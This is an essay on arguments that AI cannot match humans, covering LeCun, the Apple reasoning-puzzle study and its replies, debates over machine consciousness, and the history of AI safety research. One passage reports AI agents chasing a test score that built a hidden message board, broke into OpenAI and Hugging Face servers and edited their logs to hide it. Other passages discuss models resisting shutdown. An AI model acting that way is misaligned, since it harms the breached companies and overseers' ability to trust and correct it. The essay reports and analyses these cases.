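Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". He expects machines to match people eventually, but not by writing text one word at a time. In talks that year he gave a mathematical reason. If each new word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of *n* words stays on course is:

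(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each word wrong, a thousand-word answer has only a 37 per cent chance of being right. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so it applies to only one method of generating answers and fails for any system that can catch its own mistakes.

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published experiments that many people took as confirmation of such a limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten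 need 1,023.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less working, even though they were well under their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. One model made about a hundred correct moves on the ten-disk version before its first mistake, but only about four on a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The researchers suspected that the model had seen few examples of the river-crossing puzzle in training.

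A reply appeared within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude as his co-author. It made three objections:

- Some models had stopped writing out moves because the list was getting too long, and said so.
- The larger river puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, yet the test counted these as failures.
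- When asked for a short program that would print the moves, instead of the moves themselves, models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks.

Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Its point about the river puzzles was still correct. That July, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated some of the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river puzzles, models handled more than a hundred pairs. But the models still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, where the full list of 255 moves is well within the length they can output.

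So the Apple team was right that the models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long routine procedure, but this weakness was a poor guide to what would happen next. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small language model, along with the general strategy, and had several copies vote on it. If each copy errs independently once in a thousand times, a majority of five is wrong only about once in a hundred million, and by LeCun's formula a million moves in a row will then probably all be right.

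This took a design that people had tailored to the task, and it doesn't show that a single model had learned to work carefully. But the forecast was that the method would stop producing progress, and AI went on to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Progress could still stall later, but anyone who relies on a stall as a reason not to prepare for dangerous AI has to keep postponing the date they predict for it.

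### Slow effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish advances in AI methods from the products companies build with them and from the changes people and institutions make to use those products. They expect those changes to take decades, however fast the methods advance, so their argument doesn't depend on progress stalling.

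Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They cite a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of cases. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they also apply the term to electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant.

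Narayanan and Kapoor also question how much power extra intelligence brings. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance and human resistance limit what anyone can do. They doubt that a company would put a system that took instructions as literally as Bostrom's paperclip machine in charge of anything important, because it would already have failed at smaller jobs. A system that behaved well only during testing would get past this safeguard, and they treat that as an important engineering problem for developers to solve.

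Narayanan and Kapoor combine a forecast with a view about policy, and they have said clearly what would overturn their position. In November 2025 they published a joint article with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

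The weak point in the argument from adoption is that some dangers arise before AI is widely adopted. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, describes one case in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (September 2026). By his account, about 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly sealed off from the others, had to get the highest possible score on a test. They built a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke into servers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also edited their logs to hide what they had done. None of this depended on how quickly hospitals or factories were adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that people noticed and that the damage was limited, but that is an argument about safeguards, which slow adoption doesn't provide.

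### Talk of extinction as a distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The four researchers who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" responded that the letter was about imaginary future dangers and ignored what companies were already doing. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

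This claim is about priorities, not about what machines can do. It could be correct even if the risk of extinction is real, since a smaller harm that is happening now may deserve more attention than a larger one that may never happen. It relies on the factual assumption that attention to one kind of danger takes attention away from the other.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about AI causing catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments are good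 evidence about how readers react to headlines, but the trade-off may be sharper for legislators and research funders, who have limited time and money.

### From intelligence to consciousness

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, uses a similar argument about distraction to play down a different danger, that of mistreating machines. In October 2026 he published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* in *Nature* with the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. They conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. They want researchers to assume by default that it isn't and to treat it accordingly.

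Steve Fleming, who also studies consciousness, sets out their three reasons in a critical reply, *Unconscious by default* (2026). The first is that intelligence and consciousness are different. The second is that there are grounds to doubt computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. The third is that on several theories consciousness depends on what a system is made of. Gubailovsky (2026) explains in *Три причины, по которым ИИ не обладает сознанием*, a Russian news report on the article, that by consciousness they mean what disappears in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia.

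Fleming objects that Seth and his co-authors define intelligence too broadly, as "doing, or performing functions". Under this definition, anything a scientist could measure in an AI system counts as intelligence, including the ability to monitor its own thinking, which researchers associate with consciousness in people, so no experiment could provide evidence that a machine is conscious. That may be a fault in a scientific theory, but it makes the implication for AI risk clear. If intelligence covers everything a system does, denying that the system is conscious places no limit on what it does.

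Penrose's argument was different, because he thought that without consciousness a computer would eventually fail at something. Campero, Shiller and two colleagues offer a way to tell these kinds of argument apart. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by what they deny. Some deny that a computer can produce the right outputs for every input. Others accept that it can, but deny that it gets there by the right kind of process, or that it has the right physical make-up. Campero and colleagues also grade the objections by force, from those that leave digital consciousness possible to those that rule it out. They take no side, and disagree among themselves about which objections succeed. Six of the fourteen show the range:

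| Objection | What a digital computer supposedly lacks | Digital consciousness would be | Limits what a computer can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödelian argument | The right outputs | Impossible | Yes |
| Landgrebe and Smith on chaotic systems | The right outputs | Impossible | Yes |
| Intractability | The right outputs in a feasible time | Improbable | Yes |
| Physical timing | Steps that take the right amount of time | Still possible | No |
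| Analogue processing | The right kind of process | Impossible | Not necessarily |
| Integrated information theory | The right physical connections | Impossible | No |

Only objections about outputs could support the old dismissal of AI risk, and they are the ones that earlier critics used.

Tononi's own theory, integrated information theory, is an example of the other kind. It measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which depends on how a system's parts physically affect one another. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three tiny networks, each of which counts eight signals and then switches on its output. The networks behave identically, but the first has a high Φ, the second a lower one, and the third, taken as a whole, has none. According to the theory, a system in which signals travel only forwards, with no loops, also has a Φ of zero. Such a system can reproduce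 any input-output behaviour. If Tononi is right, then, an unconscious machine could do whatever a conscious one does, including plan a takeover.

### Digital and analogue

The science writer Roger Highfield accepts that chatbots appear to have passed Turing's test, which Penrose had not expected. But in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, Highfield (2026) revives an argument about computation. He questions whether a digital computer could reproduce the continuous, "analogue" processes of a brain, and so whether it could be conscious.

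His evidence is a result by Peter Coveney, Bruce Boghosian and Hongyan Wang about a simple chaotic process. The process starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a constant, keeps only the part after the decimal point, and repeats. If the constant is 10 and a computer stores six decimal places, then starting from 0.314159 it gets 0.14159, 0.4159, 0.159, 0.59, 0.9 and finally 0, and stays there. The true process, starting from a tenth of π, never settles down, because the digits of π never end. Storing more digits only delays the error. Real computers work in binary, and for some constants they go wrong just as badly. For most others, the results look plausible but can still contain large errors.

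The result is a good warning for scientists who trust their simulations, but it doesn't show that the process is uncomputable. A program that works out further digits of π as needed can follow the process correctly for any number of steps. The six-digit computer fails because it rounds every number to a fixed length. The brain's noise, which counted against Nicolelis's argument, matters here too. If the six-digit computer added a random digit to the end of its number after each step, it would never run out of digits, and its numbers would vary much as the true ones do.

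Highfield limits his conclusion to the case where consciousness depends on faithfully reproducing a brain's dynamics, and nobody knows whether it does. The condition is much harder to defend for intelligence, because the programs that proved new theorems did not copy a brain.

### How to treat a system that might be conscious

The dispute still has practical consequences, because whether an AI system can suffer affects what people may do to it. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which a quarter expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent expected it by 2100, but also lists Seth, Block, Searle and Bender among the prominent doubters.

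In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" that it uses to train Claude, which describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. In February it interviewed an older model, Claude Opus 3, about its preferences on retirement, then gave it a blog because its answers included a request to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since 12 November, bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), which quotes that wording, says an occasional outburst of swearing doesn't count.

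Suleyman thinks this is a serious mistake. He calls AI systems "internally hollow" and is certain that they feel nothing. If Searle's reasoning were sound, Suleyman should have little to fear from them. Yet he also writes that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity is "already an immense challenge", and *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness* (Dastin, 2026) reports that he shares Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely. He objects that a model trained to think it may have rights will act as if it has them, and may resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. Seth raised a related worry about people in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, warning that if we give AI systems rights, we may be unable to turn them off even when they act against our interests.

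Suleyman's position is consistent, since a model's behavior depends on its training, whether or not it feels anything. Häggström would say that the model has a z-belief that it deserves better. But the agents that broke into OpenAI's servers were pursuing a test score, and Suleyman doesn't suggest that they thought they had rights. Believing that it has rights might make a model harder to control, as Suleyman argues, but leaving such beliefs out of training would not solve the problem.

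He argues more convincingly that Claude's remarks about its moral status are no evidence that it has any, because Anthropic trained it on a document that raises the possibility. The same applies to a model trained to deny being conscious. Its denials would reflect the training, and we would still have to decide on other grounds how to treat it.

One such ground might be biological. Fleming suggests that moral status may depend on being alive, with a fragile body that has to keep itself going, rather than on the mental functions we associate with consciousness. We might then owe nothing to a machine that had all those functions. If he is right, people could decide how to treat AI systems without first settling whether they are conscious, and could keep the power to switch them off without guilt.

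## Did the claim of impossibility delay or shape safety research?

Safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, and on keeping people able to correct them or switch them off. Wiener described the problem in 1960, and Good's hopes for AI in 1965 depended on people being able to control it. But almost nobody worked on safety full time before 2000, and it had little regular funding until about 2015. Lucas, Dreyfus, Searle and Penrose published their best-known arguments during this period, which raises the question of whether those arguments delayed the work.

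The best evidence of delay would be a record of a funder or researcher refusing safety work on the grounds that no machine could ever match people. Without such a record, we can compare researchers who accepted the claim of impossibility with those who rejected it. If the claim was the main obstacle, those who rejected it should have done more safety work, and the work should have grown as belief in the claim declined. Influence on the content of the research is easier to trace, because writers who adapt their case to an objection often name that objection.

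### What AI researchers said in 2016

The closest thing to such a record comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which Stanford University convenes a panel of experts every five years. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)*, written by the seventeen members of the first panel, opens by dismissing the frightening AI of films and novels as fiction. They wrote that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". They accepted that people might abuse AI, but thought its potential to make driving safer and extend lives was greater.

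Russell found this astonishing, as he wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible* (2019). To his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly held that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The panel had offered no argument or evidence, and he suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against what looks like an attack.

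If Russell is right that this was the first time, the public claim came too late to have delayed safety research over the previous fifty years. Safety research was also already growing by then, since nine months earlier Russell and Tegmark (2015) had reported in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* major growth that year in funding and research on making future AI safe.

Not everyone on the panel thought such AI was impossible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, one of the seventeen members, has written that "of course" it is possible in principle, and that he would never have started working on AI if he thought otherwise. But he thinks it is very far off and that people may not be clever enough to build it. The panel's phrase "probably even possible" may just have been careless wording in a summary.

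The press still took the report as reassurance. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* told readers that they could forget about robot attacks, "at least anytime soon". A White House report from the same autumn also relied on timing. According to Quality Digest, it judged that machines with broad human-level intelligence were unlikely within twenty years. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy, and that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified. Because the report was explaining a policy decision, officials had reason to say there that such machines were impossible if they thought so.

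Russell's article lists about a dozen reasons people gave for not worrying, and impossibility is only one of them. Others are that we can always switch the machine off, that it won't have bad goals unless we build them in, and that the danger is too distant. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### How many experts answered "never"

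Researchers might have privately believed that human-level AI was impossible long before anyone said so in a report. Surveys give some idea of how many believed this.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence". They defined this as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For each probability, respondents could name a year or tick "never". Müller and Bostrom also obtained the unpublished results of votes at AI@50, a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another member of the AI100 panel, asked fellows of the main professional society for AI when they expected superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition.

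| Survey | Answers | What would never happen | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| AI@50, 2006 | 89 | People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 21% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | The chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 10% | 1.2% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | The chance reaches 50% | 4.1% |
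| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | The chance reaches 90% | 16.5% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | Superintelligence | 25% |

The wording of a survey question seems to make a large difference. AI@50 voters were twice as likely to rule out "every other aspect of human intelligence", which might include consciousness, as to rule out understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only two people said high-level machine intelligence would never be 10 per cent likely, which comes close to calling it impossible. The 28 who said it would never be 90 per cent likely may just have thought that some doubt would always remain. But 17.8 per cent chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim" from a list of research approaches, which is hard to reconcile with only two people giving the first answer.

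Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to take their survey and fewer than a third replied, so people who thought the question silly may have chosen not to answer. Two of the four groups they invited had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise. One conference was for enthusiasts of general AI, but the other attracted many critics, and Dreyfus was a keynote speaker there.

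Later surveys have mostly been about dates and methods. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it doesn't show how many thought this would never happen. In a 2025 survey of 475 people, mostly AI researchers, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but people can doubt current methods without thinking that every method must fail.

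So if the AI@50 voters answered sincerely, belief in impossibility was common enough among AI researchers in 2006 to have had some effect. In all these surveys, though, most respondents did not answer "never". Müller and Bostrom also asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity if it existed. The most-cited AI authors in their sample on average gave an 8 per cent probability to an existential catastrophe and another 13 per cent to an outcome bad on balance. Few of the field's leading researchers were working on safety at the time, so something other than disbelief was keeping them away.

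### Researchers who thought AI was possible

Minsky, McCarthy and Moravec are the best test of whether a belief in impossibility kept people from studying the dangers of AI. All three were leading AI researchers who rejected the impossibility arguments, and McCarthy and Moravec both wrote critical reviews of Penrose. If that belief was the obstacle, these three should have been free to study the dangers.

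Russell lists Minsky among the people who raised concerns about AI, and the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig credits Minsky with the example of a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. In 1984, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, Minsky warned against letting powerful programs decide how to carry out our wishes. But he never made this a research programme, and mainly studied how intelligence could arise from many simple parts.

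McCarthy worked mostly on expressing common-sense knowledge in logic. In a 1995 paper on robot consciousness, he advised against giving robots human-like emotions. This was advice about safe design, but it was a small part of his work. Moravec expected robots to replace people and did not want to prevent it, because he thought of the robots as humanity's children.

A 1972 poll suggests that these three people were not unusual. According to Müller and Bostrom, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near AI how great the risk was that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Dozens of specialists may therefore have thought the danger was real the year Dreyfus published his book, but no research on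 preventing it followed.

Russell's own career is further evidence of this. The first edition of his textbook, from the mid-1990s, has a section called "What if we do succeed?", so he was already taking the possibility of success seriously about twenty years before he began working on safety.

Yudkowsky never doubted that machines could surpass people. In 2000 he co-founded the institute that became MIRI to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. He later said he had assumed that an intelligent enough machine would work out what was right and do it, and he turned to safety when he gave up that assumption. For people like him and Moravec, the obstacle to safety work was the belief that superior machines would be good, or would be worthy successors.

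Accepting an impossibility argument didn't always stop people from worrying about the dangers of AI. Bishop believes that computers will never match the human mind, but he campaigned for controls on robot weapons.

The claim of impossibility may still have influenced students, funders or the public, who had less reason than Minsky to reject what philosophers told them. But rejecting the claim was clearly not enough to make the people best placed to start safety research do so.

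### Weak systems, lost funding and reputation

The simplest alternative explanation is that for decades AI systems were too weak to worry anyone. A 1970 program that stacked simulated blocks could not resist being switched off, and it gave safety researchers little to experiment on.

The later AI100 reports fit this explanation because concern about risk grew between 2016 and 2026 as AI systems changed enormously, while the arguments of Lucas, Searle and Penrose stayed much the same. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said that the 2016 report addressed risks only briefly and that the 2021 report showed much greater concern (quoted in ActuIA, 2021). Michael Littman, who chaired the 2021 panel, told Stanford HAI that the technology was doing things people could only dream about five or ten years earlier, and that the field was "coming to grips" with its effects on society. One of the third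 panel's main findings was that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

But some safety research needs no AI systems. Work on the Löbian obstacle began in 2013 from a theorem published in 1955. Another example is the "off-switch game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues published in 2016. A robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner, and it doesn't know which. The expected value is 0 whether it acts or switches itself off. If it waits for an owner who knows the value and will switch it off only when the action is harmful, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The robot's uncertainty therefore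 gives it a reason not to disable the switch. The probability and game theory needed for this existed by the late 1960s, so the weakness of AI systems can explain why nobody ran experiments but not why nobody did the theory.

Lack of money probably also explains part of the delay in safety research. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reported to a government research council that AI methods broke down on realistic problems because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Britain then withdrew most of its support for AI. Lighthill's argument was about intractability, and it held up AI research in general. Slower progress also postponed dangerous systems, so we can't tell whether safety work ended up further behind than it would otherwise have been.

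The funding collapses also made researchers careful about their reputations. John Markoff of *The New York Times* wrote in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of seeming like wild-eyed dreamers. Anyone who worried publicly about superintelligence risked a worse reputation. Müller and Bostrom noted that some people ignored the subject or considered it science fiction.

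By 2015, people who voiced concern about AI also faced the opposite risk, of seeming hostile to technology. Robert Atkinson, the president of a technology think tank, described the growing concern as "Luddite-induced paranoia", and Etzioni compared Musk and Hawking to weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell and Tegmark objected that many of these supposed Luddites were AI researchers.

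If Russell's suspicion of tribalism is right, fear for the field's reputation led some researchers both to call superhuman AI impossible and to avoid working on its dangers. The claim of impossibility would then not have caused the neglect. This is an inference about motives, and the AI100 panel never explained its sentence, but such a motive would account for why the report gave no argument for it.

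The timing suggests that safety research was delayed mainly because AI systems were weak and advanced AI seemed far off. The field grew rapidly soon after neural networks began to succeed at recognising images in 2012 and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. No development in the debate about Gödel's theorem explains that growth.

Impossibility arguments may have caused some delay indirectly, by taking up philosophers' time. Philosophers spent decades on whether a machine could think or understand, and much less time on what a very capable machine would do. In 2010 Chalmers remarked that most discussion of superintelligence was taking place outside universities. He guessed that academics had avoided the subject because it seemed speculative. Even without the impossibility arguments, the philosophers who wrote about the Chinese room might well not have written about controlling machines.

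### Defining intelligence by performance

The claim's influence on how people argued about risk is easier to see. Those who warned about superintelligence generally defined intelligence by what a system can do, so their conclusions don't depend on whether the system has a mind.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in a 1998 paper left open whether the machine was conscious, and the definition in his 2014 book refers to "cognitive performance". Müller and Bostrom chose a definition "based on behavioral ability" for their survey. They explained that the notion of human-level intelligence "generates resistance", which could bias the results, and that familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" would associate the survey with particular groups. This is direct evidence that they chose their words to get past objections, though they don't mention Lucas or Penrose.

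Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave the most exact definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula, the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simpler environments get more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

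The formula has no term for understanding or experience. Legg and Hutter held that if these improve an agent's performance, the measure already includes their effect, and that otherwise they are irrelevant to intelligence as the two defined it.

K is uncomputable. A program that could calculate it for every environment could also find and output an environment whose shortest description was longer than the program. That is a contradiction, because the program would itself be a shorter description of that environment. So nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, and Hutter's ideal agent, which gets the highest possible score, is uncomputable too. But ordinary programs can get as close to that score as we like. A finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight, and in each of them nearly all the expected reward comes within a finite time, so an enormous but finite table of responses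 would be enough. On this definition, an uncomputable insight like the one Penrose describes could raise the best achievable score by only a vanishingly small amount.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls machines intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and *beneficial* to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve *our* objectives. These parallel definitions show how a machine could become more intelligent without becoming safer.

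Not all these definitions were replies to the impossibility arguments. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of behaviour in 1950, before Lucas wrote on the subject. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure machine intelligence, and Russell's definition comes from his textbook with Norvig, which had adopted economists' idea of a rational agent for general use. Russell and Norvig also remarked there that most AI researchers assume machines can act intelligently and don't care whether it counts as real thinking. The definitions already existed when people who warned about risk took them up, and those people had good reasons to keep them.

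### How Chalmers dealt with the obstacles

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers gave the doubts about machine intelligence a careful answer before turning to safety. His main argument uses AI for machines of at least human level, AI+ for machines more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for superintelligence:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
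3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step has the proviso that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. "Before long" means within centuries.

The impossibility arguments challenge the first step. One of his arguments for that step is that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. Penrose would deny that a computer can emulate the brain. Another is that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, so people should be able to produce intelligence too. This argument doesn't require the brain to be computable, so it could hold even if Penrose were right.

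Chalmers answered Searle more briefly, arguing that a system whose outputs seem superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it was truly conscious or intelligent, so his argument did not depend on settling that dispute. He also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". In this version, some ability G lets its possessor build systems with more of G, and another ability H tends to rise with it. If G is skill at designing AI and H is skill at hacking computers, then a rapid rise in AI design skill will bring a rise in hacking skill, however we define intelligence.

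He then spent several more pages on obstacles to the later steps. There might be a limit to intelligence not far above the human level, or each improvement might make the next one harder. He concluded that lack of motivation was likely to be a bigger obstacle than lack of capacity, since people might choose not to go ahead. He turned to safety only after this, discussing what values to give such machines and whether to keep them in simulated worlds, cut off from ours, until we had studied them. Answering the doubts therefore took up space in the paper but didn't prevent work on safety.

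Penrose's influence is clearer in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a technical study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom of copying brains into computers. The study lists computability among its assumptions, meaning that either a Turing machine can compute the brain's activity or any uncomputable part of it makes no relevant difference to what the brain does. Emulation depends on that assumption, but Sandberg and Bostrom's later warnings about superintelligence do not.

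### Catalogues of objections

Writers on AI risk also collected the objections and answered them one by one. Turing had done the same for machine thinking in 1950, answering nine objections, including the mathematical one.

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014) mainly surveys proposals for dealing with the danger, such as regulating research, confining AI systems and designing them to have safe goals. It also covers three reasons for doing nothing. The first is that AGI is possible in principle but too distant to deserve attention. The others are that AGI would pose little risk, and that it would not be bad if machines replaced us. The order suggests that by 2014 people working on safety saw distance as the objection they most needed to answer.

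Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) contains a much longer list of objections, sorted into groups that include priorities, technical matters and ethics. The technical group includes the claims that superintelligence is impossible, that AI can't be conscious, and that we can always turn the machine off. Yampolskiy also looks for the causes of scepticism, and stresses that AI researchers have a conflict of interest because their careers and funding depend on AI. Like Russell's suggestion of tribalism, this is a plausible suspicion about motives, but it can also apply to safety researchers, whose funding depends on AI being seen as dangerous.

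Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, judged in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that most scepticism about superintelligence had so far been honest intellectual disagreement. But he warned that large companies could have a strong financial reason to promote it if governments tried to regulate AI, as tobacco companies had promoted doubts about the link between smoking and cancer.
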